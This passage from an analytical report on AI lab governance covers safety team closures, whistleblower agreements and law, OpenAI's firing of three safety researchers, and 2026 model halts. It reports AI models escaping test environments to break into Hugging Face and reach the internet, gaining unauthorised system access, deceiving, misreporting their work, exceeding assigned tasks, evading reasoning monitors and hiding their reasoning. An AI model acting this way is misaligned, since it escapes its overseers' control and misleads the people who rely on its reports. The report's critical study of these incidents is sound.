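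There is no public evidence that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has stopped a release. The company has held models back, but management made those decisions. That may have given the Trust less reason to intervene, or the Trust may have influenced decisions without public credit. No public dispute has tested its independence from management.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

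An external auditor could give directors information that doesn't depend on the chief executive, which OpenAI's board lacked in 2022 and 2023. A committee could give particular directors the time and the duty to read the results. It could block a launch only if the company gave it that power, and if it could only receive reports, the same people would approve launches as now.

The accord matters least for OpenAI, which already has such a committee, and could matter more for companies where safety decisions have had less separate oversight. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace directors. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control a majority of votes at its parent company, Alphabet. A safety committee at either company, however well informed and powerful, would last only as long as those shareholders allowed.

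Google has resisted outside control of its AI work before. The founders of DeepMind, the British lab it bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would prevent a single company from controlling powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one. Google's objection was reasonable, since it was paying for the research and would be responsible for the results. A board committee under the accord wouldn't give Google DeepMind the independence its founders wanted, because the committee's members would still be Alphabet directors.

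The accord was less than two months old when Anthropic went public, and no committee formed under it is known to have stopped a release. The signatories could make the arrangement easier to judge by publishing how often their committees delay a model or require changes, omitting technical details that could help an attacker. Kolter's committee could do the same without revealing what any director said in private.

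## Staff, computing power and freedom to speak on safety teams

A board committee can act only on dangers that someone has found and reported. Safety teams need computing power and skilled people to find those dangers, and staff need to be able to report them without expecting to lose their jobs. Commercial pressure can weaken a safety team by reducing any of these, even if nobody decides to release an unsafe model.

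### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

The original wording fixed the amount at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, though many people remember it as a fifth of everything OpenAI had, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes it that way. OpenAI could therefore keep the promise while the team's share shrank to almost nothing. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and tripled its capacity every year afterwards, the team's 20 units would be 20 percent of the total in the first year, about 7 percent in the second, 2 percent in the third and less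 than 1 percent in the fourth.

In May 2024 Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's computing budget had never come close to the promised 20 percent. Nobody has published the actual figure.

Leike confirmed the shortage under his own name when he resigned that month. Instapundit's *SKYNET SMILES*, a blog post reproducing part of a news report, quotes him as writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing resources. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. He wanted it to spend far more of its effort on security, monitoring, preparedness and the effects of AI on society, and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and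 the company had a lot more to do. Leike made these complaints before announcing his move to Anthropic, which he joined about two weeks later.

In August 2024 OpenAI told a group of senators that it had always meant the 20 percent to cover safety work across the whole company. This was at best a generous reading, since the 2023 announcement had made the promise while introducing the Superalignment team. This reading also made the promise much easier to keep, because teaching ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests would count towards the total, and long-term research could still lack computing power. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would let outsiders check whether it kept the promise under either reading. The 6 percent that Anthropic reported for a sample week in July 2026 covers safety research across that company, so it can't be compared with one team's share.

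OpenAI had reasons not to hand over a fifth of its chips at once. Chips were scarce in 2023, every team wanted more, and a new team may not have had enough experiments ready to use them. But a lack of experiments can't explain why leaders would refuse requests the team had made.

### Teams that closed

Microsoft had already cut a similar team during the rush that followed ChatGPT's release. Its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products, had about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft reduced the team to about seven in a reorganisation in October 2022, then laid off the remaining members in March 2023 along with thousands of other employees. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting that October in which vice-president John Montgomery told the team that pressure from Microsoft's top executives to get OpenAI's models to customers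 quickly was "very, very high".

Executives rarely link a cut so directly to the speed of launches. But Microsoft had closed only one of its safety teams. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and in May 2023 it said that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time.

| Date | Company | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Ethics and society | Microsoft laid off the remaining staff |
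| November 2023 | Meta | Responsible AI | Most staff moved to generative AI products |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Superalignment | OpenAI closed it and moved the work into other research groups |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | AGI Readiness | OpenAI closed it and reassigned the staff |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Mission Alignment | OpenAI closed it, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Preparedness | The Financial Times reported its closure, which OpenAI disputes |

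By May 2024, eight people known for their concern about AI safety had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer. Sutskever and Leike were the most prominent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Of ten people credited on a December 2023 announcement of Superalignment grants, only three were still at OpenAI.

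Other senior staff left afterwards. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, joined Anthropic in August. Lilian Weng, a head of safety, left in November. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, resigned in October, citing limits on what he could publish as one reason. He warned that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI. Rosie Campbell, who later testified in Musk's lawsuit, had worked on his team.

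OpenAI's Preparedness team changed leaders repeatedly. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, ran it from late 2023 until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, held the job for about eight months, then became an intern on a healthcare team. He said he wanted to get back to building things after years in management. In December 2025 Altman advertised for a new head at a salary of $555,000 and warned that the job would be stressful. In February 2026 he hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

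OpenAI said in 2025 that it had moved responsibility to its Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years. The chair serves a one-year term, which OpenAI said would balance experience with fresh perspectives. Rotation can prevent one person's habits from dominating, but a chair who expects to return to an ordinary job within a year has less reason to oppose a launch that powerful colleagues want.

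### How many people work on safety?

No lab publishes a regular headcount of its safety staff, and the few available figures measure different things. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 people at the company were working on AGI safety, down from about 30. His estimate left out people who built filters for ChatGPT or investigated misuse.

The Washington Post reported in early 2026 that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for much of the previous year. Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team wrote that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024. Anthropic's societal impacts team, which studies how people use its models, had nine members in late 2025, according to The Verge, but many other Anthropic staff work on safety. Meta's 2023 reorganisation spread responsible-AI staff among product groups,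 which makes any later count hard to interpret.

A useful count of safety staff would separate those who test models, those who study long-term control and those who enforce rules against misuse. It would also give each group's share of total staff, since a team can grow quickly and still fall behind the number of models it has to check.

### What interviews with safety staff have found

Researchers have interviewed people who work on responsible AI at technology companies, mostly on problems such as bias and privacy. These studies help show whether OpenAI's troubles are unusual, although they don't cover catastrophic risks or single out frontier labs.

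For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many described responsible AI work that reacted to outside events, especially bad publicity, and depended on people who volunteered for it alongside their official jobs. Companies often judged staff by targets that gave no credit for preventing harm.

Two years later, Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). Participants struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches. They found it hard to express their work in the metrics that managers rewarded, much as the two-task model would predict. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they needed to influence products. People who raised problems took on a personal risk, especially if they belonged to marginalised groups.

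In an earlier study, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Some worried that raising fairness problems would slow their teams down and hurt their careers. They thought a formal checklist could help, because an employee following a required procedure doesn't have to object alone.

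The samples are small, and people frustrated with their employers may have been more willing to take part. Interviews also can't measure how often a safety objection fails. Still, participants at many companies described similar problems before most of the events at OpenAI, so the problems probably don't depend only on Altman or the race towards AGI.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their savings.

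Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement and expected to give up equity worth about $1.7 million. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he hadn't known about the threat and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with the clawback terms and his signature. A chief executive can sign papers without reading every clause, so the signature doesn't prove that he knew. OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements within days, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

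On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them came from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there stayed anonymous. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes it as a call for stronger protection for staff who report dangers inside the company or to the public. The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

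- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff criticise the company openly if they protect trade secrets
- not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed

OpenAI replied that it already had ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. The Portland Press Herald (2024) reported that in July, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. In a letter to Altman published by Senator Schatz's office, five senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers and asked whether it followed the same rules itself.

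OpenAI's exit terms could distort what the public knew about its safety practices, even though the company apparently never carried out the threat. Former employees knew the most about those practices and had a large financial reason to keep quiet, so their silence before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led a well-known 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, and Wang was a co-author. The paper argued that labs should preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning. In summer 2026 some staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

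The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation published in Hindustan Times. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it, he shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt.

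Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Later that month its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

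| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He had removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked for her access to end, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

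The researchers deny leaking to The Information or sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt also denies being the source. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the article had harmed their work on limits shared across companies. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he believed OpenAI had fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing its ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

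OpenAI denied this. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the investigation had also found a significant breach of trust that the researchers' letter didn't mention. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason it fired them.

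### What neither side has documented

OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information, the policies it says the researchers broke or the additional breach of trust. Its explanation for Wang is especially hard to follow, because a spokeswoman told the Journal that the company didn't object to her having access to the executive's email. Perhaps it objected to how often she used that access or what she did with the messages. An employer can have good legal and personal reasons to keep such details private, but without them, outsiders have little to go on except the company's word.

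The researchers haven't proved a motive either. They say OpenAI gave them nothing in writing, which would explain why they can't produce a dismissal letter. But the permission Balesni describes and the support he says he had from senior people also rest on his account. Korbak's messages might have settled part of the dispute, but they were set to disappear, so he can't show exactly what he sent. He calls disappearing messages a normal security practice, and they are common in the technology industry.

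Some facts fit OpenAI's denial. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, and most evidently kept their jobs. According to thezvi, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that it let him say so. So public criticism alone doesn't explain why the company chose these three people.

Their work brought them close to information that rivals would pay a great deal for. A new architecture is a trade secret, but it may also determine whether anyone can read a model's reasoning. When Anthropic gave METR's evaluators broad access, it told its staff not to discuss architectures with them. A good-faith search for a leak would lead to people who had discussed these designs with outsiders, many of them safety researchers. Commercial secrecy can therefore disrupt safety work even if no executive wants to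 punish it.

Balesni has allowed for something like this. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports his hope that the dismissals came from a "badly executed investigation" after an exhausting summer.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on Superalignment, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said that a security warning he had sent to the board contributed to his firing. thezvi suggests that OpenAI may have explained less in 2026 because the reasons it gave in 2024 had made it look worse.

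The dismissals can frighten other employees whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. His account is second-hand, and frightened employees have good reason not to confirm it publicly. The three researchers asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Staff would then know what they could share, and the company could cite a specific rule if somebody broke it.

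OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November it chose METR as one of its outside evaluators. thezvi reports that all three nevertheless think the terms fall short of what Altman had promised.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman what information the fired researchers had shared, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to oversight bodies. According to The Next Web's *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (2026), their letter also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that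 tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time.

If the Times report is right, those employees were free to speak, but OpenAI still put its launch schedule ahead of their warnings. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

### Warnings from inside OpenAI and Anthropic

On 24 November Axios published Mills's account of fears among employees at both companies. Employees worried that executives would put profits first, and some thought their leaders had become "out of touch" with the severity of the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. They described internal models that concealed their reasoning or gave explanations designed to satisfy human monitors.

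Both companies answered that safety measures could slow their releases, but IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the article included no response from executives to the specific charge that they would favour profits. That charge is a fear about what executives will do, not a report of past conduct, and the article can't show what share of staff agree with it.

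Other researchers have given warnings under their own names. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns. The researcher, Zoë Hitzig, objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, a complaint about commercial pressure but not about tests for dangerous abilities.

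Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology might wipe out humanity this decade, and that executives expressed more fear in private than in the press. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and kept working there.

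Coxon had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Washington Times (2026). That work makes models more capable, so his resignation is weak evidence of how either company treats its safety teams. It is better evidence that fear of the race has spread beyond those teams. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Anthropic told WIRED it had always acknowledged the dangers as well as the benefits. The company also favours legally enforceable ways for developers to coordinate releases, much as Coxon does.

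### Could there be a more ordinary explanation?

Closing a safety team doesn't necessarily reduce safety work. OpenAI says it moved the work into other teams. Safety staff who work alongside a model's developers can find problems earlier and fix them faster than a separate group. Some of the safeguards OpenAI built in 2026 depended on this kind of cooperation.

A separate safety team has a leader who can ask for chips, defend a budget and disagree with product managers. If the team is dissolved and its members report to those managers, they may find it harder to object to a launch. Outsiders could tell whether the work had continued if the company said who took over each project and how much computing power each project received. OpenAI did not detail either when it closed its Superalignment team.

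People also change jobs often in this industry. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks hiring, reported in 2025 that 67 percent of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 80 percent at Anthropic. OpenAI's figure implies that about 18 percent left each year. If each of the 30 people in Kokotajlo's estimate had an independent 18 percent chance of leaving within a year, the chance of losing 14 or more would be about 0.03 percent. If each person's chance were 30 percent, the figure would still be about 4 percent.

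Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation if Kokotajlo's numbers are roughly right. But colleagues don't decide independently, and when a respected leader resigns, others often follow. The board crisis of November 2023 also unsettled the whole company, and Murati and other senior people with no special safety role left in 2024. Rivals were offering AI researchers very high pay, and several people who left OpenAI's safety teams continued the same work at Anthropic. Their departure weakened OpenAI but didn't necessarily reduce safety research in the industry.

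Public comments from former staff also come disproportionately from people who were worried. In a hypothetical team of 100, 30 people are worried about their employer's attitude to safety and the rest are content. Nine of the worried people and seven of the contented ones leave. If six of the worried leavers and one of the contented leavers speak publicly, 86 percent of those who speak will be critical, although 70 percent of the original team was content.

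Current staff have the opposite bias, because they have salaries, shares and friendships to protect. After October 2026, some may also fear dismissal. If they say nothing, it could be because they are satisfied or because they are being cautious.

More than 1,300 current employees of frontier labs signed the July 2026 letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Wang guessed that they made up 8 to 10 percent of frontier-lab staff. Signing the letter didn't mean accusing an employer of neglecting its safety team, but the number of signatures suggests that concern about speed extends beyond a few people who quit.

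Employees also have some power over their leaders. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that labs fear losing people they need if staff conclude that they work for "the bad guys". Competition for talent rewards labs for impressive models, but it can therefore also protect safety work. It protects researchers best when they are scarce and can easily find another job, and less when their shares haven't vested or their visas depend on their employer.

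### What whistleblower law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected frontier-lab employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab can't punish them for reporting what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects these employees when they report that the lab has broken SB 53.

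An employee can take the report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send the employee monthly updates on the report. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

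SB 53 doesn't list METR, Redwood Research or journalists among those who can receive a report, so any claim under it by Korbak, Balesni or Wang would probably have to rest on warnings they gave inside OpenAI. They would need to show that those warnings described a danger serious enough to qualify and helped cause their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to produce the evidence it has kept private. A worry that the whole industry is moving too fast might be too general to count as a specific danger.

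Federal law mostly protects people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Under SEC rules, no company, public or private, may stop anyone from telling the agency about possible securities violations. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company went public. An employee who had good reason to believe that Anthropic had misled investors about its safety testing might be protected for reporting it. Reports of dangers that involve no lawbreaking or deception of shareholders are harder to fit into these rules. Senator Chuck Grassley, who questioned OpenAI about its employment agreements in 2024, introduced a bill in 2025 that would more broadly protect people who report AI dangers and security weaknesses.

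Since August 2026, European Union whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They protect people who report breaches to their employer or the authorities. They can also protect people who go public after those reports have produced no adequate response, or because they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger. These protections come closer to what the 2024 letter requested, but most of the people who build and test American frontier models work in the United States.

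## When leaders delayed or cancelled a model

Employees told Axios they feared their executives would put profits first, though their companies have sometimes done the opposite. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all delayed a model or interrupted work on one, and most of the known cases are from 2026.

Halting a model because of a problem found internally is better evidence that safety can outweigh commercial pressure than halting one after a public incident. Regulators, customers and reporters expect a lab to act after a public incident, so stopping may harm it least. When only its staff know about a problem, its leaders could launch anyway and hope that nobody notices.

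| Halt in 2026 | What prompted it | How long it lasted | What customers had instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview, April | Internal finding about hacking ability | Access still limited in June | Anthropic's other models |
| Anthropic stops cyber tests and some training, July | Internal review, begun after OpenAI's break-in became public | Several weeks, longer for some training | Models already on sale |
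| OpenAI stops some training, August | The break-in, and internal findings about Astra | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | GPT-5.6, then GPT-6 Astra |
| Meta delays a Muse model, by September | Safety and security concerns, according to Meta | Not public | Earlier Muse models |
| OpenAI stops training and testing its top models, September | An alert from its own monitors | 11 days | GPT-6 Astra |
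| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal test results | Permanent | GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra |

### Claude and GPT-4, 2022–2023

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. No accident or failed test prompted the decision. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, by which time it was no longer far ahead of what the public could already use.

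By waiting, Anthropic let OpenAI become the company most people associated with chatbots. But Anthropic was a young research company with no product on sale, so it gave up possible future income and had no customers to disappoint.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it the following March. In between, it adjusted the model and had more than 50 outside experts look for dangers. It also asked forecasters how the launch might affect competition between labs. They predicted, according to the model's system card, that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would do less to speed up the race, but OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months.

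Commercial work continued while OpenAI tested GPT-4. OpenAI released ChatGPT with an older model in November 2022. In February 2023 Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to some users, and later confirmed that it ran on GPT-4. The testing therefore delayed OpenAI's own launch of GPT-4 by more than it delayed the public's first use of it.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced that it wouldn't release Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's hacking abilities. It gave access to selected organisations instead. By June it had given more than 150 of them access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

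Anthropic has never published an estimate of the sales it lost, although it warned investors that the restriction might reduce revenue. It also moved staff away from building products to sell. Gizmodo reports that from early April the company reassigned many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic wrote that this work took priority over other work, including research, where necessary.

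Withdrawing a model is harder once customers have it. When Anthropic suspended its latest models in June, customers in cybersecurity and technology complained. The head of one email security company told Bloomberg Government that Mythos didn't necessarily need restricting yet. Limiting access from the start avoids most of this anger, so it can hurt a lab less than withdrawing a model later.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

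In mid-July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. Transformer reports that the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which held answers to the test. OpenAI found out about a week later, according to Fortune (2026), and has since deactivated the unreleased model.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI said it paused because of the break-in and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, both of which were already public. Altman himself defended the pause, saying that the whole field needed shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally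 in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, an AFP report, described this as the run that would produce Astra. That is probably wrong, because OpenAI began releasing Astra only six days after the restart.

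The new security standards caused "significant costs and delays" to OpenAI's research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In mid-August many jobs were still waiting for staff to move them to safer environments, and OpenAI moved its safety research first. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Unlike a two-week pause, this extra demand lasts as long as the monitoring does.

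The monitoring rules also give safety staff some power to interrupt work. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas OpenAI's handling of the GPT-4o update that flattered users put it on the testers with doubts.

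On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own cyber evaluations. It stopped all of them the same day, when staff found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. A week later it disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The earliest incidents dated from April.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. OODA Loop reported that some were still on hold at the end of August, pending manual review or better monitoring. External cyber evaluations had resumed by then, according to Reuters. Anthropic hasn't published the cost of these halts.

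To its credit, Anthropic stopped its evaluations before outsiders had complained about them. But the timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, and Anthropic took about three months to notice the first incidents. Even leaders who are willing to halt a model need tests that give them a reason to do it, and Anthropic later conceded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

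### GPT-6 Astra: a warning, a pause and a launch

On 2 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions by its model Astra to 10 long-standing mathematical problems. Five days later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that the company couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. OpenAI suspended much of its work on the model, and on 18 August it still had no timetable for resuming that work.

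OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, the first it had given to any model. The rating meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited group of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

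The sequence took 27 days. OpenAI disclosed a danger before it was sure the danger was real, stopped profitable work, and withheld the most dangerous abilities from most customers. It had little choice about stopping the work under its own framework's rules for Critical models. But OpenAI also launched the model two days after giving it the company's most serious rating.

Two days may have been enough, since staff had been preparing safeguards for weeks. Outsiders had little way to check, because key test results were still private in August (Ali, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra may be 'Critical.' The proof is still private*). They also can't measure the delay without knowing when OpenAI originally planned to launch. Astra is better evidence that OpenAI will restrict a product than that it will cancel a launch.

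### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September OpenAI's monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. After this finding, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The Associated Press connected the pause with incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, so leaders may also have been responding to public pressure.

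The date the pause ended is somewhat uncertain. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that OpenAI had "only recently" resumed training, after cutting off its models' internet access. Perhaps some work restarted on 1 October and the rest later.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, while the pause was still in force. It had planned to release the model in October through ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, called such decisions "a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

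Part of the problem came from making the new model better at avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain said it was hard to train a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. Customers want that persistence, so commercial pressure helped create the fault that stopped the release.

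This cancellation is the strongest counterexample to the view that AI labs always give in to commercial pressure. The public had never used the model, and OpenAI could have described its faults in a system card and launched on time. It instead cancelled the model at an awkward time for its business. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

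But OpenAI also gave up relatively little by cancelling. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days, and OpenAI had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The September pause might have delayed an October launch anyway.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. According to its system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

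OpenAI cancelled one model partly because the model reported its work badly, then released a successor that was still worse in one aspect of reporting than the model already on sale. The successor's fault may be much milder than the cancelled model's, and OpenAI disclosed it. But without the cancelled model's scores, outsiders can't tell how much improvement OpenAI made in the 50 days or whether it applied the same standard to both models.

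### Meta's Muse

Meta is the other company known to have delayed a model that year. In September, as other chief executives called for a slower pace, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

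Zuckerberg used Meta's delay to argue that companies can pace themselves, so he had an interest in presenting it as a safety decision. The public doesn't know what testers found, who objected or how long Meta waited. The case would be valuable if Meta published more about it, because Meta's models have lagged behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company trying to catch up has more to lose from a delay.

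### What OpenAI requires since November

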